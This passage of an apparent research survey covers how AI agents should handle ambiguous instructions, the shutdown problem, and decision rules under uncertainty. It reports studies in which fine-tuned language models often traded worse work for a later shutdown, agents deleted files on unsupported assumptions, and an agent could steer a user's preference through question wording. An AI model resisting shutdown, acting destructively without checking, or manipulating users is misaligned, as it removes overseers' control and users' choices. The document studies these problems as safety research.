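In their follow-up paper, Benavoli and colleagues extend the assistance game to a user with several utility functions. When the agent defers, the user accepts the proposed act only if it is better than the status quo under every utility function. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) associates this kind of rule, called inertia, with the economist Truman Bewley.

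The paper shows that deferring to a user who makes no errors is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better under every utility function. If the user makes errors, deferring is always dominated when the agent has no uncertainty, but only in some cases when the agent is uncertain.

Maximality permits any option that no other option dominates, so it can let an agent delete a folder without the user's approval. Suppose the agent knows both of the user's utility functions. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0 on each, and deleting it is worth 10 on one and −100 on the other. The user would refuse a proposal to delete it, so deferring is also worth 0 on each. Neither deferring nor deleting dominates the other, so the agent may do either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the agent takes no action when its options are incomparable. This would protect the folder, but it is a rule added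 to maximality.

The guarantee can even fail if the agent averages over its uncertainty before comparing its options, as it does in the version with a single utility function. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth 4 for tidiness and −2 for the record, or −2 for tidiness and 4 for the record. The user would refuse it in either case, so deferring is worth 0 on both counts. Acting at once has an expected value of 1 on both, so it dominates deferring, even to a user who makes no mistakes. This case has the same structure as Lederman's coin toss, and an agent that satisfied Negative Dominance would not prefer to act alone.

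Before it can play this game, the agent has to learn that the user has more than one utility function. Benavoli and colleagues let the user select several options from a list when none is clearly best. In one simulation, a program recovered the broad shape of two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices. The program was given the number of functions, which would be unknown for a real user.

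Forcing the user to pick one option hides the conflict between the two utilities and can make the user seem error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues model a person whose weighting of the two utilities changes from one occasion to the next. The person's answers vary most when the utilities disagree strongly, as they do about deleting the folder, and don't vary at all when one option is better on both utilities.

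An agent can learn about a user's incomplete preferences without having a credal set. Benavoli and colleagues' program uses a single, precise distribution over possible pairs of utility functions. In reply to critics who want agents to use sets of probabilities, they argue that how an agent learns is separate from what it learns about. This seems right, and it means that incomplete preferences are not in themselves a reason for the agent to have imprecise beliefs.

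### Priorities that cannot be outweighed

The same paper uses a different tool for the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes that instruction, and otherwise does its work well. Each act has two parts: whether the agent shuts down, and how it handles its task. The paper assumes that preferences about one part do not depend on the other, so total utility is the sum of a utility for each part. It proves that the agent can meet the requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on what the user has instructed.

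Obeying must also be worth more than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Suppose obeying is worth 100 and each completed task is worth 30. The agent shuts down if that means abandoning three tasks, worth 90 in total, but resists if it means abandoning four, worth 120. A larger reward for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Ordinary utilities like these are called Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains add up to more than any large one. An infinite reward would not work either, since infinity plus 30 is no different from infinity plus 60, and the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

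Lexicographic utility, which is non-Archimedean, avoids both problems. The agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties. It therefore prefers shutting down with no tasks finished to resisting shutdown and finishing a thousand, but between two ways of obeying, it still prefers the one that finishes more tasks.

According to the paper's title, AI safety "requires" such utilities, but the argument depends on the number of tasks having no limit. If a designer can cap what the agent could gain by disobeying, a large enough finite reward has the same effect. Strict priorities also work badly when outcomes depend on chance. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to drive out for coffee because any drive might kill someone. Likewise, an agent whose first priority was never to delete anything the user wanted to keep could hardly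 delete anything when instructions were ambiguous.

They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They also assume that the user makes no errors about shutdown, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes the user's expected utility. They leave how to build the priority into a real system for later work. The shutdown result uses a single utility function for the tasks, so it does not depend on incomplete preferences.

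### Incomplete preferences in the agent

Thornley proposes giving the agent itself incomplete preferences, whatever the user's preferences are. The agent would have preferences between possible runs of the same length, but none between runs that end in shutdown at different times. This lack of preference has to survive small improvements to either run, because if the agent were merely indifferent, any small bonus for a longer run would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

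Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind will not give anything up just to change when it is likely to be shut down. One example involves an agent that wants only to make paperclips:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximized the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, since resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing it yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each time of shutdown. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is useless to anyone else.

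The argument works only if resisting shutdown uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but discusses exceptions, such as an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much usefulness for safety. In one example, an agent can press a button to run longer and collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. Thornley replies to a related worry by showing that the agent can still invest, for instance by forgoing $1 for the user now to earn $3 later. But the ability to invest does not help when the agent needs to run longer to be useful. Thorstad also doubts that the proposal is needed to prevent catastrophes, since an agent that cared about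 human preferences would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing was dangerous.

Cullen and colleagues tested the idea on four language models, which they fine-tuned with a reward that shrank when a model kept choosing the same time of shutdown (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). They then let each model choose whether to do worse work in exchange for a higher probability of a late shutdown. In one question, accepting lowered the score from 3 to 1 for an early shutdown and from 9 to 7 for a late one, but raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral model would always decline. The table shows how often the models accepted.

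| Model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning for neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

The training shifted behavior in the intended direction, but all four models still paid to delay shutdown most of the time. When the expected gain was smaller, two of them did so slightly less than half the time.

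### Whether the gaps last

An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of permitted choices that leaves it worse off. Suppose it accepts one change that gains 1 for tidiness and loses 3 for the record, then another that loses 3 for tidiness and gains 1 for the record. Its preferences don't rank either change against doing nothing, but together the changes lose 2 for tidiness and 2 for the record. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem, but Thornley points out that designers need only train a machine to do it.

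A resolute agent may, however, come to act as if its preferences were complete. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains how this could defeat a shutdown button. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If nobody does, the result will be mediocre, though a better one is possible. The agent has no preference between a pressed button and either result. It could cause the button to be pressed in 20% of cases, where the result would have been mediocre, and prevent a press in another 20% to get the better result. The chances would then be 50% for a pressed button, 30% for the mediocre result and 20% for the better one, which the agent prefers to the original chances. The button would be pressed as often as before, but not always when people want it to be.

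In a comment on the post, Thornley accepts that resolute agents can act as if they had filled the gaps in their preferences, but argues that this cannot reverse the preferences they already have. If resisting shutdown has a drawback for the agent, it already prefers not to resist, and filling gaps elsewhere will not change that. The reply seems sound, but it relies on the same claim that resistance nearly always has some drawback.

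It is also less reassuring about an undecided user. To avoid making both of the bad changes above, an agent that accepts the first must refuse the second. After enough such decisions, the agent will be trading tidiness against the record at a fairly definite rate that the user never chose.

### When asking creates the preference

The agent could ask the user to choose the rate, but the user may form a preference only in response to the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that the preferences people express change over short periods and vary systematically with the presentation of the options. The agent's wording can therefore influence the answer.

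Suppose, as before, that the user will settle on archiving with probability 0.8 if the agent suggests it first, and 0.5 if the agent suggests deleting first. Archiving is worth 10 to a user who comes to want it, and deleting is worth 8 to a user who comes to want that. Suggesting archiving first then has an expected value of 9.6, compared with 9 for suggesting deleting first. An agent that maximizes the user's eventual satisfaction will therefore suggest archiving first, although the extra 0.6 comes from steering the user and not from learning anything. A credal set does not remove this incentive. If the 0.8 could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, suggesting archiving first would still have an expected value of at least 9.4.

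A designer could reduce the steering by having the agent vary the order of the options and accept "I don't mind" or "I can't decide" as answers. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* counts an attraction as a preference only if it lasts a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes of context, so the agent could also ask again later in different words. But asking again means interrupting the user twice, and the first answer may influence the second.

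If the user is still undecided, the agent has a reason, not included in either column of the table, to archive the folder. The user can delete archived files later, but cannot recover deleted ones if they come to want a complete record.

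## What experiments with agents that ask questions show

### How often agents ask

An ordinary language-model agent does not assign explicit probabilities to the possible meanings of an instruction. It either acts or asks a question, and several studies have counted how often it does each.

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Thirty of the tasks were ambiguous or left out details. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that "organizes files and makes the directory look nice". The directory contains two scripts, and agents often ran one because of its name, without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. On average, the models decided to act on an unsupported assumption in 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks and carried out the action in 42.6%. The two smallest models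 finished only 16.6 to 20% of these actions, mostly because they lacked the skill. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the figures do not estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

In the maintenance jobs that Ji and colleagues designed, Claude Haiku asked a question in 38.3% or 44.5% of runs, depending on the software it ran in. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and acted in 83.0%. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but not when the action was vague or when a mistake would affect shared systems, so they do not seem to consider the stakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in another program, perhaps because Codex gives the model a tool for asking the user.

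*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which a partner tells the model which piece to place. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns when the pieces were described in text, while the newer GPT-5.5 asked in 8.8%. Both models and the older GPT-4.1 more often took no action when the probabilities they stated were more spread out, and nearly all their questions named the piece they might confuse with the right one. So their behaviour tracks their uncertainty to some extent, even though they rarely ask.

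Some questions are also unnecessary or don't address the ambiguity. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus was told to "clear each one up", referring to three items. It cleared one, a usage history, without settling what the phrase meant, then asked about the other two only because it could not find them. In another case, an unnecessary question delayed a harmless action. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answering agents' questions would raise their success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was underspecified, but would do much less to stop them from violating constraints.

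### Comparing a question with an action

The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, called REVOIR, handles an ambiguous request in five steps:

1. A language model writes five interpretations of the request.
2. The model scores each interpretation from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.
3. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would satisfy a user who meant each interpretation. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
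4. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines the reply that a user with each interpretation would give, updates the weights, and drafts and scores a new answer. The weighted average of these scores, minus a penalty for long messages, is the value of asking.
5. The assistant asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

In the folder example, scores of 1 for "delete" and 9 for "archive" would give p = 0.1, and scores of 2 and 8 would give p = 0.2. A one-point change in each of the language model's scores can therefore change whether the agent archives or asks.

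Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the assistant on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer.

| Method | Average number of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
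| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until one interpretation is likely enough | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Choose questions by how much they reveal about the user's meaning | 5.32 | 0.540 |
| Ordinary agent that reasons in words | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 |
| Agent shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

Asking helped, but with this model the ordinary agent did almost as well as REVOIR. The gap was larger with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, because ordinary agents built on those models asked very little and gave worse answers. More reasoning did not fix this, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at anything above low reasoning effort, and other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer instead of checking whether they have understood the request.

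In one result that went against the method, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered immediately than when it used any of the interactive methods. When the user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions, and the scoring did not penalise irrelevant extra answers. But an agent told to clear out a folder cannot carry out every interpretation of the instruction.

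In another version of the test, users could correct an unsatisfactory answer. With the largest allowance for long messages, REVOIR then asked 2.58 questions per conversation instead of 5.57 and relied on an average of 1.27 corrections. This is sensible when a wrong answer wastes a few seconds, but if an agent has already deleted something, a correction may come too late. The method can handle such cases if its designer includes the loss in the payoffs. These experiments did not test that, because no answer could do lasting harm.

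The other test, ADAPT, simulates household tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as making an omelette for someone who might want non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% of those of new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, so the examples added 6.5 percentage points. Improving a single prior with examples of other people's preferences may therefore help an agent considerably before its designer needs a set of distributions.

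All the users in these tests were language models. Nine people judged whether the final answer was satisfactory in a sample of the question-answering conversations, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR still worked when users gave unhelpful replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time, although its model of the user did not account for such replies.

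### Learning when to ask

A question is only worth asking if the agent uses the answer well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore measured the value of questions by trial. During training, they stopped a conversation partway and continued it several times with the same simulated user. In some continuations the agent asked a chosen question, and in others it carried on as normal. The question's value for that agent was the difference in average success, which could be negative if the agent misused the answer. They trained a small model to predict this value, and the finished agent asks whenever the highest prediction is above zero.

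With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, against 50.5% for the best alternative, and 84.0% against 77.5% on a test of whether the agent could tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. The system never lists the possible readings of an instruction or assigns them probabilities. But its training averages success over the simulated users' goals, so in effect it relies on a single probability distribution over those goals, which the designers chose when they built the training environment.

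Huang and colleagues also tried guiding the training towards the questions that reveal most about the user's goal. This lowered scores on airline and telecom tasks by 3.3 and 2.0 points compared with no guidance. A question can reveal a user's preference without helping the agent choose. For example, asking which airline a user prefers is useless if the same airline operates both available flights, whereas asking when the user must arrive may settle the choice. Information can still be a useful training signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding a model for questions whose answers made the user's true goal seem more likely to it. This improved success on customer-service tasks by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps on average.

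Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, used a simpler method that needs no training. The prompt tells the agent to report its confidence in its next action and, separately, its uncertainty about the request. A request uncertainty of 0 means that the request is complete, 0.5 that at least one detail is open, and 1 that critical details are missing. The agent must ask a question if its request uncertainty is 0.5 or more. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two collections and scored agents on whether they asked about those tasks, penalising both missed and needless questions. On household tasks, the average score across five models was 73% higher than for agents that reported only one confidence.

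The threshold was hard to set. At 0.5, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household tasks but only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping tasks. At 0.75, it asked about only 3.7% of the incomplete household tasks, while DeepSeek-v3.2 still asked about 98% of them, so models clearly use the scale differently. The extra reporting also seemed to distract the agents, whose average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Because the threshold ignores payoffs, an agent that follows it treats an unspecified detail about a deletion the same way as one about a file name.

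### Conformal prediction

Some systems keep a set of possible readings and ask when the set has more than one member. One way to build the set is to drop the least likely readings. In *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026), a robot that interprets speech and pointing keeps the most probable targets, stopping once their probabilities total at least 90%. It then rescales those probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question if the expected benefit of asking exceeds the penalty for it. This works when every mistake is equally bad, which is an assumption of their model. It would be dangerous in the folder example, because an agent that gave "delete" a probability of 0.92 would drop "archive" and delete the folder, even though deleting had an expected value of 1.2 and asking had an expected value of 9.

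The 90% in that method depends on the model's own confidence, which may be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking the model against past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for robots called KnowNo. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score.

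Suppose the designers want the set to contain the right action at least 90% of the time, and have 99 past instructions with known right answers. They score each instruction by subtracting the model's confidence in the right answer from 1, so a high score means the model did badly. They then take the 90th smallest score. The score of a new instruction of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the one they took. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.15. It acts if one option remains and otherwise asks the person to choose.

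The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are poor, but poor confidences make the sets larger and lead to more questions. If people always answer correctly, the robot also completes at least 90% of its tasks. Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and reduced the help needed by 10 to 24% compared with other methods. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence the model gave to a right action at any step.

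But the guarantee covers only the average over many instructions, and the failures could all occur where mistakes do the most harm. With the cutoff at 0.15, an agent with a confidence of 0.9 in "delete" and 0.1 in "archive" would delete the folder without asking. If those confidences were accurate, deleting would be worth −1 on average. The designers could require a 99.9% success rate, but they would need at least 999 past cases, and the agent would ask more often about harmless choices.

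The 90% guarantee also requires new instructions to come from the same source as the past ones. A new user at an unfamiliar organisation may mean something different by "clear out", and the guarantee would then no longer apply. The argument for a credal set was strongest in this situation, so conformal prediction does not remove the need to represent ignorance about a new user.

Later systems extend the method. KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whichever action it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system predicts the outcomes of the robot's possible movements and adds "none of the above" to the options. The robot acts if the prediction set contains one movement, asks the user if it contains several, and requests further training if only "none of the above" remains. The system performed 30% better in ambiguous situations than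 methods without calibration. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a chatbot that keeps asking questions until a model rates the request as clear enough. Designers can choose how often the chatbot must have asked enough questions before it answers, and a higher rate requires more questions.

### Sets of readings and sets of distributions

A conformal set contains possible readings of an instruction, such as "delete" and "archive", while a credal set contains probability distributions over those readings. Either set can be large when the other is small. If an agent knows that half of such requests mean "delete", its credal set contains one distribution, but its conformal set with the 0.15 cutoff contains both readings. If it knows only that the probability of "delete" is between 0.9 and 0.99, its credal set contains infinitely many distributions, but its conformal set contains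 only "delete", whichever distribution supplies the confidences.

KnowNo builds its set from one distribution, the language model's confidences. Its questions are therefore no evidence that imprecise probabilities make agents ask more.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, did use credal sets. They trained several adapters (small additions to the same language model) on the same data with different settings. Each adapter gives its own probabilities for the possible answers, and the credal set contains these distributions and all their weighted averages. The system then applies the interval dominance rule, which eliminates any answer whose upper probability is no higher than another answer's lower probability. If one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise it returns all the remaining answers.

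Manchingal and colleagues argue that averaging the adapters' predictions hides disagreement. Five adapters that each prefer a different answer can have the same average as five that all spread their probability evenly. Keeping the whole set of predictions distinguishes these cases. The intervals that Yang and colleagues elicited were similarly meant to distinguish ignorance from a question with several right answers.

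On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to a single answer 73 to 91% of the time and was right in 89 to 98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the text accompanying the questions, it committed 65 to 71% of the time, down from 87 to 92%. On open-ended questions with accompanying text, the system was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than a method based on a single model's answers when both answered the same share of questions. This is the best evidence so far that a credal set can help a language model decide when not to commit to an answer.

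However, the system's uncertainty was about facts, and there was no user to ask. Its basic rule also compares probabilities and ignores payoffs. If the adapters' probabilities for "delete" ranged from 0.6 to 0.95, the rule would commit to "delete", since the upper probability of "archive" is only 0.4, even though asking would be better than deleting under every one of those distributions. Adding an adapter can also widen the intervals but never narrow them, so a designer could make the system more hesitant just by training more adapters.

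### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare an agent with a credal set to one with precise probabilities on the same unclear instructions. Work on credal sets has mostly dealt with other tasks. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) concerns classification, and *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) studies ambiguity aversion in agents that face urn-like choices without instructions. Systems that ask users questions rely on single distributions, thresholds or conformal sets. They show that an agent can ask useful questions without a credal set, but not whether it would do better with one.

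A fair comparison could start by giving both agents the same adapters. Suppose five adapters give "delete" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5. The precise agent averages them to 0.134 and archives the folder, because archiving has an expected value of about 9.2 and asking has a value of 9. The maximin agent asks, because the expected value of archiving could be as low as 7. If the maximin agent made fewer serious mistakes over many such cases, the reason might be its credal set or just that it asked more often. To tell which, the experimenters would need a second precise agent whose threshold for asking is set so that it asks as many questions as the maximin agent. They would also need to test the credal set with several decision rules, since an optimistic agent with the same five adapters would archive.

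The frequencies of the possible readings would have to be known for some instructions and unknown for others. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) points out that the true distribution of what people mean is intractable to collect and changes with time, place and the individual. Experimenters could avoid this problem by choosing the frequencies themselves. For example, they could have a simulated user mean "delete" 40% of the time and show the agent none, three or a thousand past requests.

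The simulated users' replies would need to vary too. A maximin agent should ask readily when it expects a clear answer, but it may accept a loss to avoid an answer it cannot interpret. A test with only clear replies would miss this weakness. The unhelpful replies Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used are a start, but a "yes" to "Should I delete the folder or archive it?" would be a harder test.

Finally, some of the possible mistakes would have to be serious and irreversible, and rare mistakes are hard to measure. If one agent wrongly deleted a folder in 1% of runs and the other in 0.5%, the experimenters would need about 4,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Matsnev ran each method on 100 tasks per collection, which was enough to show large differences in how often agents ask. In 100 runs, the worse agent would make one wrong deletion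 on average, and the better one would probably make none.

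## Learning systems that plan for the worst distribution

Nobody has compared precise and imprecise agents on unclear instructions, but researchers have built or designed many systems that keep a set of models and plan for the worst one. Some sets model how the world works, such as whether archiving the folder in the example would bring down a server. Others model what the user wants, such as whether they wanted to keep the files. An agent can often learn about servers by watching them, but it usually has to hear from the user to learn what the user wanted, so results about world models apply to unclear instructions mainly by analogy.

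### When no hypothesis is true

Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees when one of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy, argues that an advanced agent in the real world cannot have a true hypothesis, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe just part of the world. For example, "every other bit is a 0" leaves the remaining bits open, so it corresponds to a credal set containing every distribution that fits. The agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation, as if an adversary called Murphy chose the worst environment in the set. If the world is not adversarial, the agent will do better than its guarantee.

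Infra-Bayesianism also changes how the agent learns. Suppose a fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

| Environment | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 for saying "heads", 0 for "tails" | 1 for saying "tails", 0 for "heads" |
| Reverse heads | 0 for saying "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected 0.5. Naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only the remaining possibilities finds both answers equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by also counting what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This adds 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, so "tails" again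 guarantees 0.5 and "heads" only 0.25.

The same bookkeeping removes the information aversion in the example of the coded reply, where a maximin agent would give up value to avoid hearing a "yes" or "no" that it could not interpret. An infra-Bayesian agent that hears "yes" still counts what it would have gained or lost if it had heard "no" and acted. Acting still guarantees a value of 1, while doing nothing has a worst-case value of −0.5, so the agent acts and loses nothing by asking. However, it also acts after hearing "no", as a resolute agent would.

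### Bandits with a trap

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for simple repeated choices. They tested it on bandits, games in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. When they gave it a single precise hypothesis, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

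In one game with two arms, the chance of winning 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some pulled the first arm and risked an average as low as 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. Their agent would keep pulling that arm however often the first did better. They defend this because an adversary might be baiting the agent, but most users are not doing that.

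In the more informative game, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also sometimes lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm paid more, but not to whether the world was risky. The table shows the median regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with a player who knew everything.

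| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without knowing how common risky worlds were, but it did badly when most worlds were safe. Its regret of 39.6 equals 99 pulls of the worse arm in a safe world, each losing 0.4. In effect, the agent learned which arm had the higher reward and then avoided it. In the same setting, the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in only 1.5% of its runs. At a loss of 1,000 per catastrophe, that averages roughly 15 per run, less than half the infra-Bayesian agent's regret.

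A less extreme prior would also have prevented most of the disasters. The regrets imply that the trap went off about once in a hundred pulls. If so, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid the trap whenever it assigned a risky world a probability above 4%. The agent that failed had assigned it 1%, when the true probability was 99%.

The infra-Bayesian agent was also safe only because its designers had included the trap among its hypotheses.

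Aryal and colleagues also tried a case where the environment reacts to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1. The agent correctly left the second box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. Users can also react to an agent's policy, for instance by writing vaguer instructions once they know the agent always checks.

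### When the worst case is computable

Planning for a whole set of models can take too much computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, studied this problem in a game where every hypothesis assigns a credal set to each act. In each round, the learner chooses an act, an adversary picks a distribution from that act's set under the true hypothesis, and the learner sees the outcome. Regret here is how far the learner falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

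An efficient method is known for one linear case, in which the acts and outcomes are points inside balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting an act to its average outcome. The method's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, and no method can do much better. At that rate, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was after 100.

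Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in polynomial time. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all ways to divide probability among a finite list of results. Finding the best act is then hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best act is easy but learning is hard.

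A short list of acts avoids this problem because existing bandit algorithms can handle it. An agent choosing between deleting, archiving and asking could use a worst-case rule with little computation. But if it had to choose one of these three treatments for each of 20 files, there would be about 3.5 billion possible plans, and it would have to compare them all unless the problem had some structure it could use.

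### Handing over to a mentor

The closest formal link between pessimism and asking for help is an agent designed by Cohen and Hutter, which plans for the worst of its most probable world models and can let a mentor act instead. Before each act, the agent calculates the highest value that any of its plans can guarantee across those models. It then samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. The agent lets the mentor act if the mentor's value exceeds its own guaranteed value by more than a random margin, or if its own guaranteed value is 0, the lowest possible value because all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

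Suppose the mentor's value is 0.9 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter suggest. If the agent's best plan guarantees 0.8, the agent hands over to the mentor with a probability of 5%. If it guarantees only 0.2, the probability is 35%. Pessimism lowers the value the agent assigns to its own plans, so it asks for help more often.

This works because the agent is less pessimistic about the mentor than about its own plans. In the hotel example, a maximin agent that did not know how often the user made mistakes assumed the worst and booked the room on its own. If Cohen and Hutter's agent had also judged the mentor by the worst case, it could hardly ever have rated the mentor above its own best plan, because it could follow the mentor's plan itself. A designer who wants pessimism to produce deference therefore has to choose what the agent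 is pessimistic about.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything that the mentor would never do. The agent can still outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

Limiting the agent's set of models is one reply to the objection that planning for the worst case leads to paralysis. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and their agent ignores the least probable models. But identifying those models requires a precise prior, so someone who adopted a set of distributions because no prior seemed justified can't use this reply.

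The result applies to unclear instructions only by analogy. The agent observes a reward after every action, so it does not have to work out what a sentence meant. The mentor also acts in the agent's place, while a user who answers a question leaves the action to the agent.

### Worst cases over the user's goals

A forum post, *is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning*, asks whether Murphy could choose the user's goals as well as the environment. If so, an agent might have no reason to learn what the user wants, because it would expect the worst possible goals anyway.

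This does not follow in the folder example. An agent that knows nothing about what the user meant can guarantee 4 by archiving and 9 by asking, because an answer lets it choose a different act for each reading. The worry is justified when one act already guarantees the best result possible under the worst reading. If that result is 4, no answer can raise the guarantee above 4, even if it would bring a large gain under another reading.

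Minimax regret avoids this difficulty by comparing each act with the best alternative under the same goals. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses it both to plan and to choose questions. The agent knows how its acts affect the world but knows the user's rewards only within ranges. It chooses the plan whose worst-case regret is smallest, then asks whether a particular reward is at least as large as the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves that range.

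For example, suppose deleting the folder is worth between −100 and 10 to the user, archiving it is worth between 4 and 10, and renaming it is worth between 0 and 1. The agent starts with archiving, whose regret could be as high as 6 if deleting is worth 10 and archiving only 4. Because the value of deleting is very uncertain, the agent asks whether it is at least −45. If the user says no, archiving is certainly best, and the agent can stop asking without knowing the exact value of any option.

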